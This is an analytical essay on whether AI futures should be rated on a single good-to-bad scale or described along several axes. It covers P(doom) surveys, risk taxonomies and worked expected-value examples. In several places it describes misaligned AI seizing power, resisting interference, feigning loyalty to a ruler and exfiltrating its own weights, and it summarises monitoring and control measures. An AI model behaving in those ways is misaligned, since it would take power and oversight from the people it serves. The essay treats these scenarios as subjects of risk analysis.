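# AI futures on one scale or several axes: how the framing changes decisions

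## What does it mean to put AI futures on one scale or on several axes?

Governments, companies, funders and researchers who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to compare possible futures, and they usually do so in one of two ways. Some place the futures on one scale from good to bad, or give a single probability of disaster. Others describe each future along several axes, such as who holds power, whether AI systems do what people ask of them, and how fast control changes hands. Both approaches simplify, and two planners who agree on every fact about the technology may still rank precautions differently because they used different approaches.

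### Two takeovers

In one possible future, AI systems that nobody controls take power. A company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work, but the system has aims that its designers did not intend. Power and resources are useful for almost any aim, so the system has a reason to accumulate them and to stop people from interfering. If it is capable enough, it succeeds. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls this an "AGI takeover catastrophe".

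In another future, the AI works perfectly, and a head of state replaces soldiers, police officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. Today even dictators depend on many people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or stay at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how obedient systems would end that dependence. Strikes are no longer effective once machines do the work, and the new ruler can discard even the allies who supported the coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would count this as an "AGI misuse catastrophe".

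On a scale from good to bad, both futures sit near the bottom, because in each almost everyone loses any say over how the world goes, possibly permanently. It is unclear which is worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, partly because developers can reward decent behaviour in AI systems and watch for lapses, while a person who seizes absolute power is likely to be ruthless and may be vengeful. He also gives reasons to think an AI takeover would be worse. It would be evidence that the developers' methods had failed, and people know far less about the values of future AI systems than about the values of other people.

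The precautions are much easier to tell apart. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Google DeepMind plans to guard against uncontrolled AI. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue the wrong aims, using AI to help people check its work. In case the training fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an untrusted insider. These defences are designed to catch a system that works against its developer's intentions, so they would not flag an army that the developer built to obey the ruler.

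Forethought recommends different measures on the question of who rules. AI systems should refuse to assist with coups, governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military systems to stage a coup. AI companies should share their most capable models with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

The two lists do overlap. An audit for hidden aims might uncover a model's own agenda or a secret loyalty that a chief executive had planted. But the central technical goal, making AI do what its operators want, helps prevent uncontrolled AI while also giving a would-be dictator one of the things he needs. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, nobody can carry out a plan for dictatorship with systems that do not follow instructions. They treat this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances and argue that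 some ways of aligning AI need not increase the danger of misuse.

### The two framings

A single-scale framing describes AI futures only by how good or bad they are, or only by the probability that they are bad. Suppose two researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe, informally called P(doom), at 10%. One might attribute nine percentage points to uncontrolled AI and one to human rulers, while the other reverses those proportions. Their shared figure would not help a funder choose between paying for better monitoring of AI models and paying for legal limits on military AI.

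A multi-axis scenario set is a small group of described futures that differ on several features of the world, not only in how good they are. One example is *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG. Its two main variables are pace (whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off) and concentration (whether a single dominant actor leads or several compete). It combines these into five scenarios with two endings each. In the scenario called "Plateau", progress stalls and AI spreads widely in small, cheap, useful forms. In one ending, this continues. In the other, a late technical advance produces a powerful model that anyone can download, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Both endings follow from the same slow, decentralised beginning, so where a future starts on the axes does not determine how good it will be.

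A single variable can guide action if it describes the world and not just how good the outcome is, so the number of variables doesn't fully separate the two framings. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that promotes scenario planning for AI, discusses "optimistic", "intermediate" and "pessimistic" scenarios from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. These scenarios differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, and they call for different work. Better techniques help developers build beneficial systems if safety is achievable, but if it isn't, the most useful thing research can produce is convincing evidence of that. One variable can still miss a great deal. On difficulty of safety alone, the ruler with the obedient army could belong among the optimistic scenarios, because that ruler's AI does exactly as instructed.

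### Probability, value and permanence

An intervention is anything a government, company, funder or researcher could do to change which future comes about. A law is an intervention, and so is a research grant or a decision to delay the release of a model. To compare interventions whose results are uncertain, people often use expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

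expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × its value) + (probability of outcome 2 × its value) + …

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. In the example, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance that one of them does so during the century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. It would also bring less cultural and moral diversity and more authoritarian control, which would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%.

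Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival without the world government is worth 100. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. With it, survival is certain but worth only 95, so the expected value is 95. A planner who looks only at the probability of extinction will choose the government, while one who looks at expected value will reject it unless the permanent loss is smaller than 1%.

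Expected value is a single number, and anyone who has to choose must eventually rank the options, which is a fair point in favour of the single scale. But calculating expected value requires probabilities and values, and estimating those requires knowing what an intervention does. In the example, the missing 5% comes from reduced diversity and increased control, which a planner who recorded only the odds of extinction would have left out.

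An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, so people can survive one. Forethought counts a permanent global totalitarian regime, as well as a future of almost no value in which a misaligned AI disempowers humanity but keeps the species alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. Both takeovers described above would therefore qualify if they were worldwide and permanent.

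Other disasters can be enormous without being existential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for widespread harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity can eventually recover. A dictatorship that its citizens overthrow after ten years would be terrible but not existential.

Lock-in means that an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes permanent or very hard to reverse. AI could make lock-in easier, because a ruler could leave AI systems in place to pursue the same goals long into the future. Lock-in can happen without an existential catastrophe. The world government in the example locks in a loss of 5%, which is permanent but not drastic, and a locked-in arrangement could even be good. But lock-in removes the chance to correct mistakes, so people who think it is near have a reason to care about the details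 of whatever is about to become permanent.

### Four routes to a bad future

A route is the causal path by which a future goes wrong. Four of them account for much of the discussion of advanced AI.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Takeover by uncontrolled AI is the extreme case.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid.

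Power concentration means that a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting, largely unchecked power, whether through a coup or a quieter method.

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any planned seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could cause this by weakening both explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the influence people have because institutions need their work.

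A single future can involve more than one route. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself. Forethought's report on coups describes a leader who seizes a country with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves. Counting that scenario under both power concentration and misalignment would exaggerate the total risk.

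Classifications also differ, most of all in where they put power concentration. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, and place power concentration among "systemic" risks, which arise as AI becomes part of larger social systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the ruler with obedient AI as a misuser. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives power concentration its own category in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, has three categories, none of them specifically for power concentration.

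| Classification | Main categories | Place of a ruler with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung | Takeover by misaligned AI; misuse of aligned AI | Misuse |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse; misalignment; systemic | Systemic, under power concentration |
| Windows on Theory | Misuse; misalignment and loss of control; concentration of power; geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism; "hot mess" | A separate family |
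| Shah and colleagues | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural | Unclear if the developer's own leader gives the orders |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic | No separate heading |

The unclear case arises because Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's harmful instruction "against the intent of the developer". If the head of an AI company plans the coup, it is hard to say whose intent counts as the developer's. Misalignment does not fit either, because the AI is not defying its developer. Their structural category is also excluded, since one person's change of heart could have prevented the harm. They say that their four areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They chose them to group harms that call for similar countermeasures, which is a sensible aim for a developer. That aim also leads them to leave structural risks out of scope,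 largely because a company can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

Even a shared term can mislead readers if its meaning differs between documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, which could include harm from a weapon that one person builds with a model's help.

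Some researchers describe a risk along several dimensions instead of giving it a single label. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) profiles gradual loss of control as a risk that nobody intends, that many agents contribute to, and that follows a nonlinear path from cause to harm. This profile suggests that, with no single culprit to stop, much of the response has to come later on that path, in how society adopts AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

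### Which differences matter

Futures differ in more ways than anyone can plan for, so the choice between one scale and several axes should depend on which differences would change what someone should do now. These differences are decision-relevant distinctions. Convergence Analysis uses a similar idea, "strategic parameters", for features of the world that determine which interventions are appropriate or likely to work.

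A distinction's moral importance is a poor guide to whether it passes this test. Whether a misaligned AI exterminates humanity or preserves it like the giant panda matters morally, but it may make no difference to an engineer deciding how closely to monitor a model this year, because the same monitoring guards against both. Whether the danger comes from an AI that disobeys or from a person it obeys can affect a decision even if the two outcomes are equally bad. The answer also depends on who is deciding, since a legislature can require several suppliers for military AI and an engineer cannot.

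Barak describes a distinction between control and distribution that often passes the test. Some dangers are reasons to restrict advanced AI to governments or trusted parties and to keep research secret, but concentration of power is a reason to spread access widely and to make governments and AI companies more open about how they use AI. A planner who knows only that a future is bad therefore cannot tell whether to restrict access or widen it. Barak expects neither extreme to work well.

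## What do single-number estimates of AI risk tell us?

P(doom), a person's probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, is the best-known single number about the future of AI. It began as shorthand on an internet forum around 2009 and came into wider use in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent AI researchers started giving their own figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Scribner (2026) reported a day later, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that questions about P(doom) were increasing.

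### What counts as doom

Some people who give a single number for AI risk are estimating only the chance of extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes clear that he means this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) before he discusses any numbers. Others also count futures in which people survive but permanently lose their say over what happens. Still others are estimating the chance that AI systems escape human control, which could happen with few deaths and might be reversible.

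The broadest estimates cover any sufficiently bad outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome at 20%.

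Human extinction, loss of control over AI, and the disempowerment of humanity overlap, but they are different events. If a dictator ruled with an obedient AI army, almost everyone would call the result very bad, but humanity would not be extinct and the AI would still be under human control. Whether humanity as a whole had lost its power would be debatable, since one person would have more of it than ever.

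Suppose someone assigns a probability of 3% to extinction, 5% to a future in which people survive under permanent AI rule, and 4% to a permanent worldwide dictatorship. That person's P(doom) is 3%, 8% or 12%, depending on whether "doom" includes only the first outcome, the first two, or all three.

Real forecasts vary even more depending on the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) what they expect from AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's results for May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 5% by 2050 if AI advances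 rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly.

### What the estimate assumes

People who agree on the event can still assume different time limits and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three estimates of extinction risk by people who work on AI. The table shows them beside the estimates above.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Time limit or condition |
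|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A "catastrophic" outcome | None stated |
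| Median expert, Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 10% | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |

Williams's figure is seven times Hubinger's, but Williams assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, and Hubinger names no such condition. If Williams expects governments to step in, Williams's estimate without that assumption may be closer to Hubinger's. Williams allows only three years, though, which widens the gap.

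Estimates also lose their original time limits when people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's time limit, "within the next decade", and a few lines later describes the same estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030.

Another hidden condition is whether anyone builds advanced AI at all. For catastrophes that require it,

P(doom) = P(advanced AI is built) × P(doom if it is built).

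One person might think there is a 50% chance that someone will build advanced AI and a 20% chance of doom if they do. Another might be certain that someone will build it and put the chance of doom at 10%. Both have a P(doom) of 10%. Once advanced AI is built, the first person's P(doom) rises to 20%, while the second person's stays at 10%.

For planning, the most important assumption behind a risk estimate is what people will do about the danger. Someone may give a low number because they expect governments and companies to take strong precautions. If listeners treat that number as a reason to relax, those precautions become less likely. An estimate that assumes no precautions, on the other hand, can make disaster sound more settled than the forecaster believes.

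Wording and audience can shift answers a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on AI existential risk at Harvard University. The organisers took a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added word, the audience's choice to attend and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may each explain part of the gap, but these figures don't show how much.

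### A number as a badge

P(doom) has also become a way to tell which camp someone belongs to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a debate that is starting to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Published estimates range from effectively zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Critics complain that people on each side use an opponent's number as a reason to stop listening.

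Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what lay behind such differences and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes concern, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Still, two people with different numbers can use the clusters to find something to discuss, such as whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off.

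Shendruk makes a more basic objection, that a percentage sounds scientific but is not based on data. There is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so nobody can count how many failed.

### The case for a number

Defenders of P(doom) reply that a speaker can easily fix the ambiguity by stating the event, the deadline and the conditions, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. Words are no clearer than numbers, because "a serious risk" might mean 1% to one person and 50% to another. Even a rough figure is informative. If one participant in a policy debate puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and another at 50%, that difference may explain most of their disagreement, and asking for numbers reveals it quickly. It hardly matters here whether the second person would really say 40% or 60%.

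A number also allows comparison. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This is a good argument for taking safety work seriously, whatever the cause of extinction, but it doesn't show which research would achieve that reduction.

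The median expert on the panel estimated that, if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. A government could use these two numbers when deciding how much attention to give AI relative to pandemics and nuclear war, even without knowing how AI might cause such a catastrophe.

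The last advantage is that people can score forecasts. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored this way, because extinction happens at most once and nobody would be left to check. But people can score the same forecasters on nearer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. The group's median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests of skills that AI needs to do AI research. That is a reason to trust the group on the pace of progress, but much weaker evidence that they are right about the chance of it ending badly.

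### The AI Impacts survey

The most-cited figures on researchers' views come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed the field in 2016. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

One question told respondents to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then spread 100% over five boxes for the long-run effect on humanity:

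- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and this group made up about a third of the whole sample. Most researchers who took catastrophe seriously, giving it at least a 5% chance, therefore thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

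P(doom) includes only the probability given to the last box. The median for that box was 5%, but a person who gave it 5% might have put most of the remaining 95% in "extremely good" or in "on balance bad", which are very different expectations. Recording all five boxes preserves this difference, though they still measure only how good or bad the future is.

The survey also put one of three more direct questions to each respondent. Their wording differed slightly, and AI Impacts assigned them at random.

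| Cause of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row is odd because the narrower question had the higher median. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it should not be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that a specific danger is easier to imagine than an unspecified one. If so, the answers partly measure how vivid the question is. Question wording had a far larger effect in a different study that Grace and colleagues cite, where college graduates gave estimates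 of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of other unlikely events.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen, and that such vagueness draws attention away from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He thought the survey focused on how much to worry when the field needed careful analysis of each risk.

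Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She told Scientific American that the separate worries reinforce one another as reasons for caution. This is a fair defence of a single number when the decision is whether to be careful, because the reasons for concern do add together. They stop adding together once someone has to choose which dangers to guard against, because a precaution against one may do nothing about another.

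Van Erven's complaint is also a little too broad. One of the three direct questions named loss of control, and a separate part of the survey asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Seventy-three per cent of those who answered it thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share said so of AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, these ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.

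Sampling is the other common worry, since only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that people who had thought very little about the subject gave the same 5% median on the extinction questions as everyone else. The result is therefore unlikely to come from people who were especially worried about AI. Grace concedes that it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some wrote in dangers other than extinction, and the words "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

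The 2023 results are now dated. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous such problems. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they were not on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026.

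Researchers' estimates of the danger are also a poor guide to what they want done about it. In 2023, the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5%. That year, 35% of those asked said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 39% said faster. Three years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so this may not be a change of opinion. But researchers in both surveys answered direct questions about a decision, so their preferences don't have to be inferred from a probability.

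### More recent forecasts of AI's overall impact

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a newer version of the good-or-bad question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

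The experts' 57.5% and the 68% from 2023 come from different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show a fall. AI Impacts asked about all of humanity in the long run and counted people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The panel asked about one country over two decades and recorded the direction each person expected.

Answers to the follow-up questions show that an overall verdict can combine positive and negative expectations. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, so many must have held both views.

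The panel also asked how big AI's impact would be by 2040, whether good or bad. It used a scale that ranks technologies by importance, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. An expert can raise their forecast of the size of AI's impact without changing their view of how good or bad it will be.

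The ninth wave, which produced the forecasts of mass death, included a separate question about political power. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A future in which this happens and nobody dies would not count toward the panel's estimate of catastrophe.

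### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the cause

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked the question that P(doom) leaves out. They wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, received 75 responses and published the main results in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had occurred:

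- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems that developers accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and people die out or lose all influence.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which ends in catastrophe.
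- People deliberately misuse AI in some other way.

A sixth option covered everything else. The medians were fairly even, at 10 to 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". (Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%.) Anyone who saw only these figures would think the researchers had no strong opinions about what was likely to go wrong.

Individual respondents did have opinions, and they disagreed a great deal. Someone with no opinion would give each of the six options about 17%, but 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the named scenarios. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The average distance between an answer and the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

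Multiplying these answers by the total gives the probability of a catastrophe from each cause. Suppose again that two researchers both have a P(doom) of 10%, but one attributes 70% of it to misuse and the other 5%. The first then puts the probability of a catastrophe from misuse at 7% and the second at 0.5%, a fourteenfold difference that their shared total hides. This pair is hypothetical, because the survey asked only about causes, not the total, but the spread of answers makes it likely that such pairs exist. Splitting P(doom) by cause would still hide their disagreement if only the median for each cause were reported.

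The survey has clear weaknesses. It was small, and most of its respondents came from organisations that already considered AI dangerous. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty). They also answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The list of scenarios has aged too, and has no separate category for a ruler who uses obedient AI to seize permanent power. Some respondents might have counted this as misuse and others as "other". The "other" category had the highest median, which suggests that the five named scenarios left out much of what worried people. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett said they would do many things differently in another round.

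A questionnaire can ask for both the total risk and its cause. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, did this with 241 AI language models, using the first of the three direct questions from AI Impacts. The middle 90% of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same range for human researchers ran from 0% to 70%. The models also agreed on the cause, choosing loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never choosing malicious use. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. The models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so 241 similar answers may amount to little more than one. People who ask a chatbot about the danger may therefore get the impression of a consensus that human experts have never reached.

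Estimating each risk separately gives planners more information than a single number does. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On a business-as-usual path, they judged 18 more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

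## When does a good-to-bad scale lose what a decision needs?

A good-to-bad scale can lose a great deal of what a decision needs when a planner uses it to describe the world at the start of an analysis, because two situations that look equally bad may respond very differently to the same action. The scale is harmless at the end, when the planner has worked out what each action would do and is ranking them.

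Expected value belongs at the end. Ranking actions by it is the orthodox theory of rational choice under uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, and what an action gains depends on what it changes:

gain from action a = Σ (change in the probability of outcome i caused by a) × (value of outcome i)

The symbol Σ means that the planner does this multiplication for every possible outcome i and adds the results. If an action moves two percentage points of probability from a future worth 0 to one worth 100, its gain is 0.02 × 100 = 2.

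The formula does not include the current probability of disaster, so that probability matters only as far as it helps someone predict the changes. To predict them, they usually need to know where the danger comes from.

### Two worlds with the same P(doom)

This example and its numbers are invented. A good future is worth 100 and every bad future is worth 0. In both worlds the chance of a bad future is 30%, but the four routes to one contribute different amounts in each.

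| Route | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 20% |
| Power concentration | 10% | 4% |
| Misuse | 5% | 3% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% | 3% |
| Any bad future | 30% | 30% |

A planner can take one of three actions, all equally cheap:

- Action A is a large programme to make AI systems do what their operators want. It cuts the probability of misalignment by 40%, but raises that of power concentration by 20%, because obedient systems are also useful to a would-be ruler.
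- Action B is a set of legal limits on who may command powerful AI. It cuts the probability of power concentration by 40%.
- Action C merges all advanced AI development into one central project. It cuts misalignment by 30% and misuse by 40%, but raises power concentration by 70%.

These percentages are relative, so in World 1 action A's 40% cut lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 6%. Action A also raises the chance of power concentration from 10% to 12%. The total chance of a bad future falls from 30% to 28%, and the expected value rises from 70 to 72. In World 2, action A lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to 12% and raises the chance of power concentration only from 4% to 4.8%, which brings the expected value to 77.2.

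| Action | Expected value in World 1 | Expected value in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70 |
| A: alignment programme | 72 | 77.2 |
| B: limits on command | 74 | 71.6 |
| C: central project | 68 | 74.4 |

The best action is B in World 1 and A in World 2. The central project does more harm than good in World 1 but is clearly useful in World 2. Someone who knows only that P(doom) is 30% can fill in the row for doing nothing, but not the other rows.

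The reversal could easily disappear with different invented numbers. The example proves only that equal totals can lead to different answers. Whether real precautions reduce one danger while increasing another is an empirical question.

The example also adds the routes' probabilities as if only one route could happen. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) instead treats risks as independent, so the probability that humanity survives all of them is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. On that assumption, P(doom) is about 27% in World 1 and 28% in World 2, and the ranking of the four options within each world doesn't change.

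Multiplying the chances of survival makes a bigger difference when risks are very large. Elga and colleagues describe two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%).

### Attaching P(doom) to an action

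One possible fix is to ask for a separate P(doom) for each action. In a thread reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "you want action-conditional doom". In World 1, P(doom) is 28% with action A, 26% with B and 32% with C. Ranking the actions by these numbers gives the correct order.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Readers of the post raised good objections. One asked whose policy this would be, since a treaty, a national regulator and a handful of AI companies can do very different things. Another pointed out that a policy changes the probability of extinction and rarely reduces it to zero. A third preferred to estimate the probability of a bad outcome given both the facts about misalignment and the strategy people adopt. In the example, this reader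 would fill in the whole table, with a column for each state of the world and a row for each action.

A full table of probabilities is not enough if some bad futures are worse than others. Suppose a future under concentrated power is worth 30 instead of 0, perhaps because most people still live in comfort. A 10% chance of that future in World 1 then adds 3 points to the value of doing nothing.

| Action in World 1 | Concentrated power worth 0 | Concentrated power worth 30 |
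|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 73 |
| A: alignment programme | 72 | 75.6 |
| B: limits on command | 74 | 75.8 |
| C: central project | 68 | 73.1 |

Action B's lead over A shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, and the central project becomes very slightly better than doing nothing. If concentrated power is worth more than about 33, A scores higher than B. The probabilities haven't changed, so two planners could agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to do.

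This sensitivity matters little near the point where two actions tie, because the wrong choice there is only slightly worse than the right one. If the true value of concentrated power were 40, a planner who wrongly chose B would lose only 0.4 points. The larger danger is that people argue about probabilities when they actually disagree about how bad a dictatorship would be.

### What it is worth to know the cause

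Before choosing, a planner might pay for research into which world they are in. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains the value of information as the benefit of learning the answer to a question before making a choice. Decision analysts often measure it as the expected gain from knowing the answer when choosing.

Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and every bad future is again worth 0. Without research, the planner must choose one action for both worlds. Action A averages (72 + 77.2) ÷ 2 = 74.6, while B averages 72.8 and C averages 71.2, so the planner chooses A. With research, the planner chooses B in World 1 and A in World 2, which averages (74 + 77.2) ÷ 2 = 75.6. The information is therefore worth 1 point, as much as cutting P(doom) by one percentage point.

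All of this benefit comes from cases where the planner learns that World 1 is true and switches from A to B. If World 1 had only a 10% chance of being true, the planner would rarely switch, and the research would be worth 0.2 points. The research is worth most, about 1.5 points, when that chance is 74%, the point at which A and B tie. Research that could never change the choice is worth nothing to this planner.

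Forecasters sometimes use the same term for how much they expect the answer to a question to change a forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the risk. The questions expected to change that estimate most scored highest. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual.

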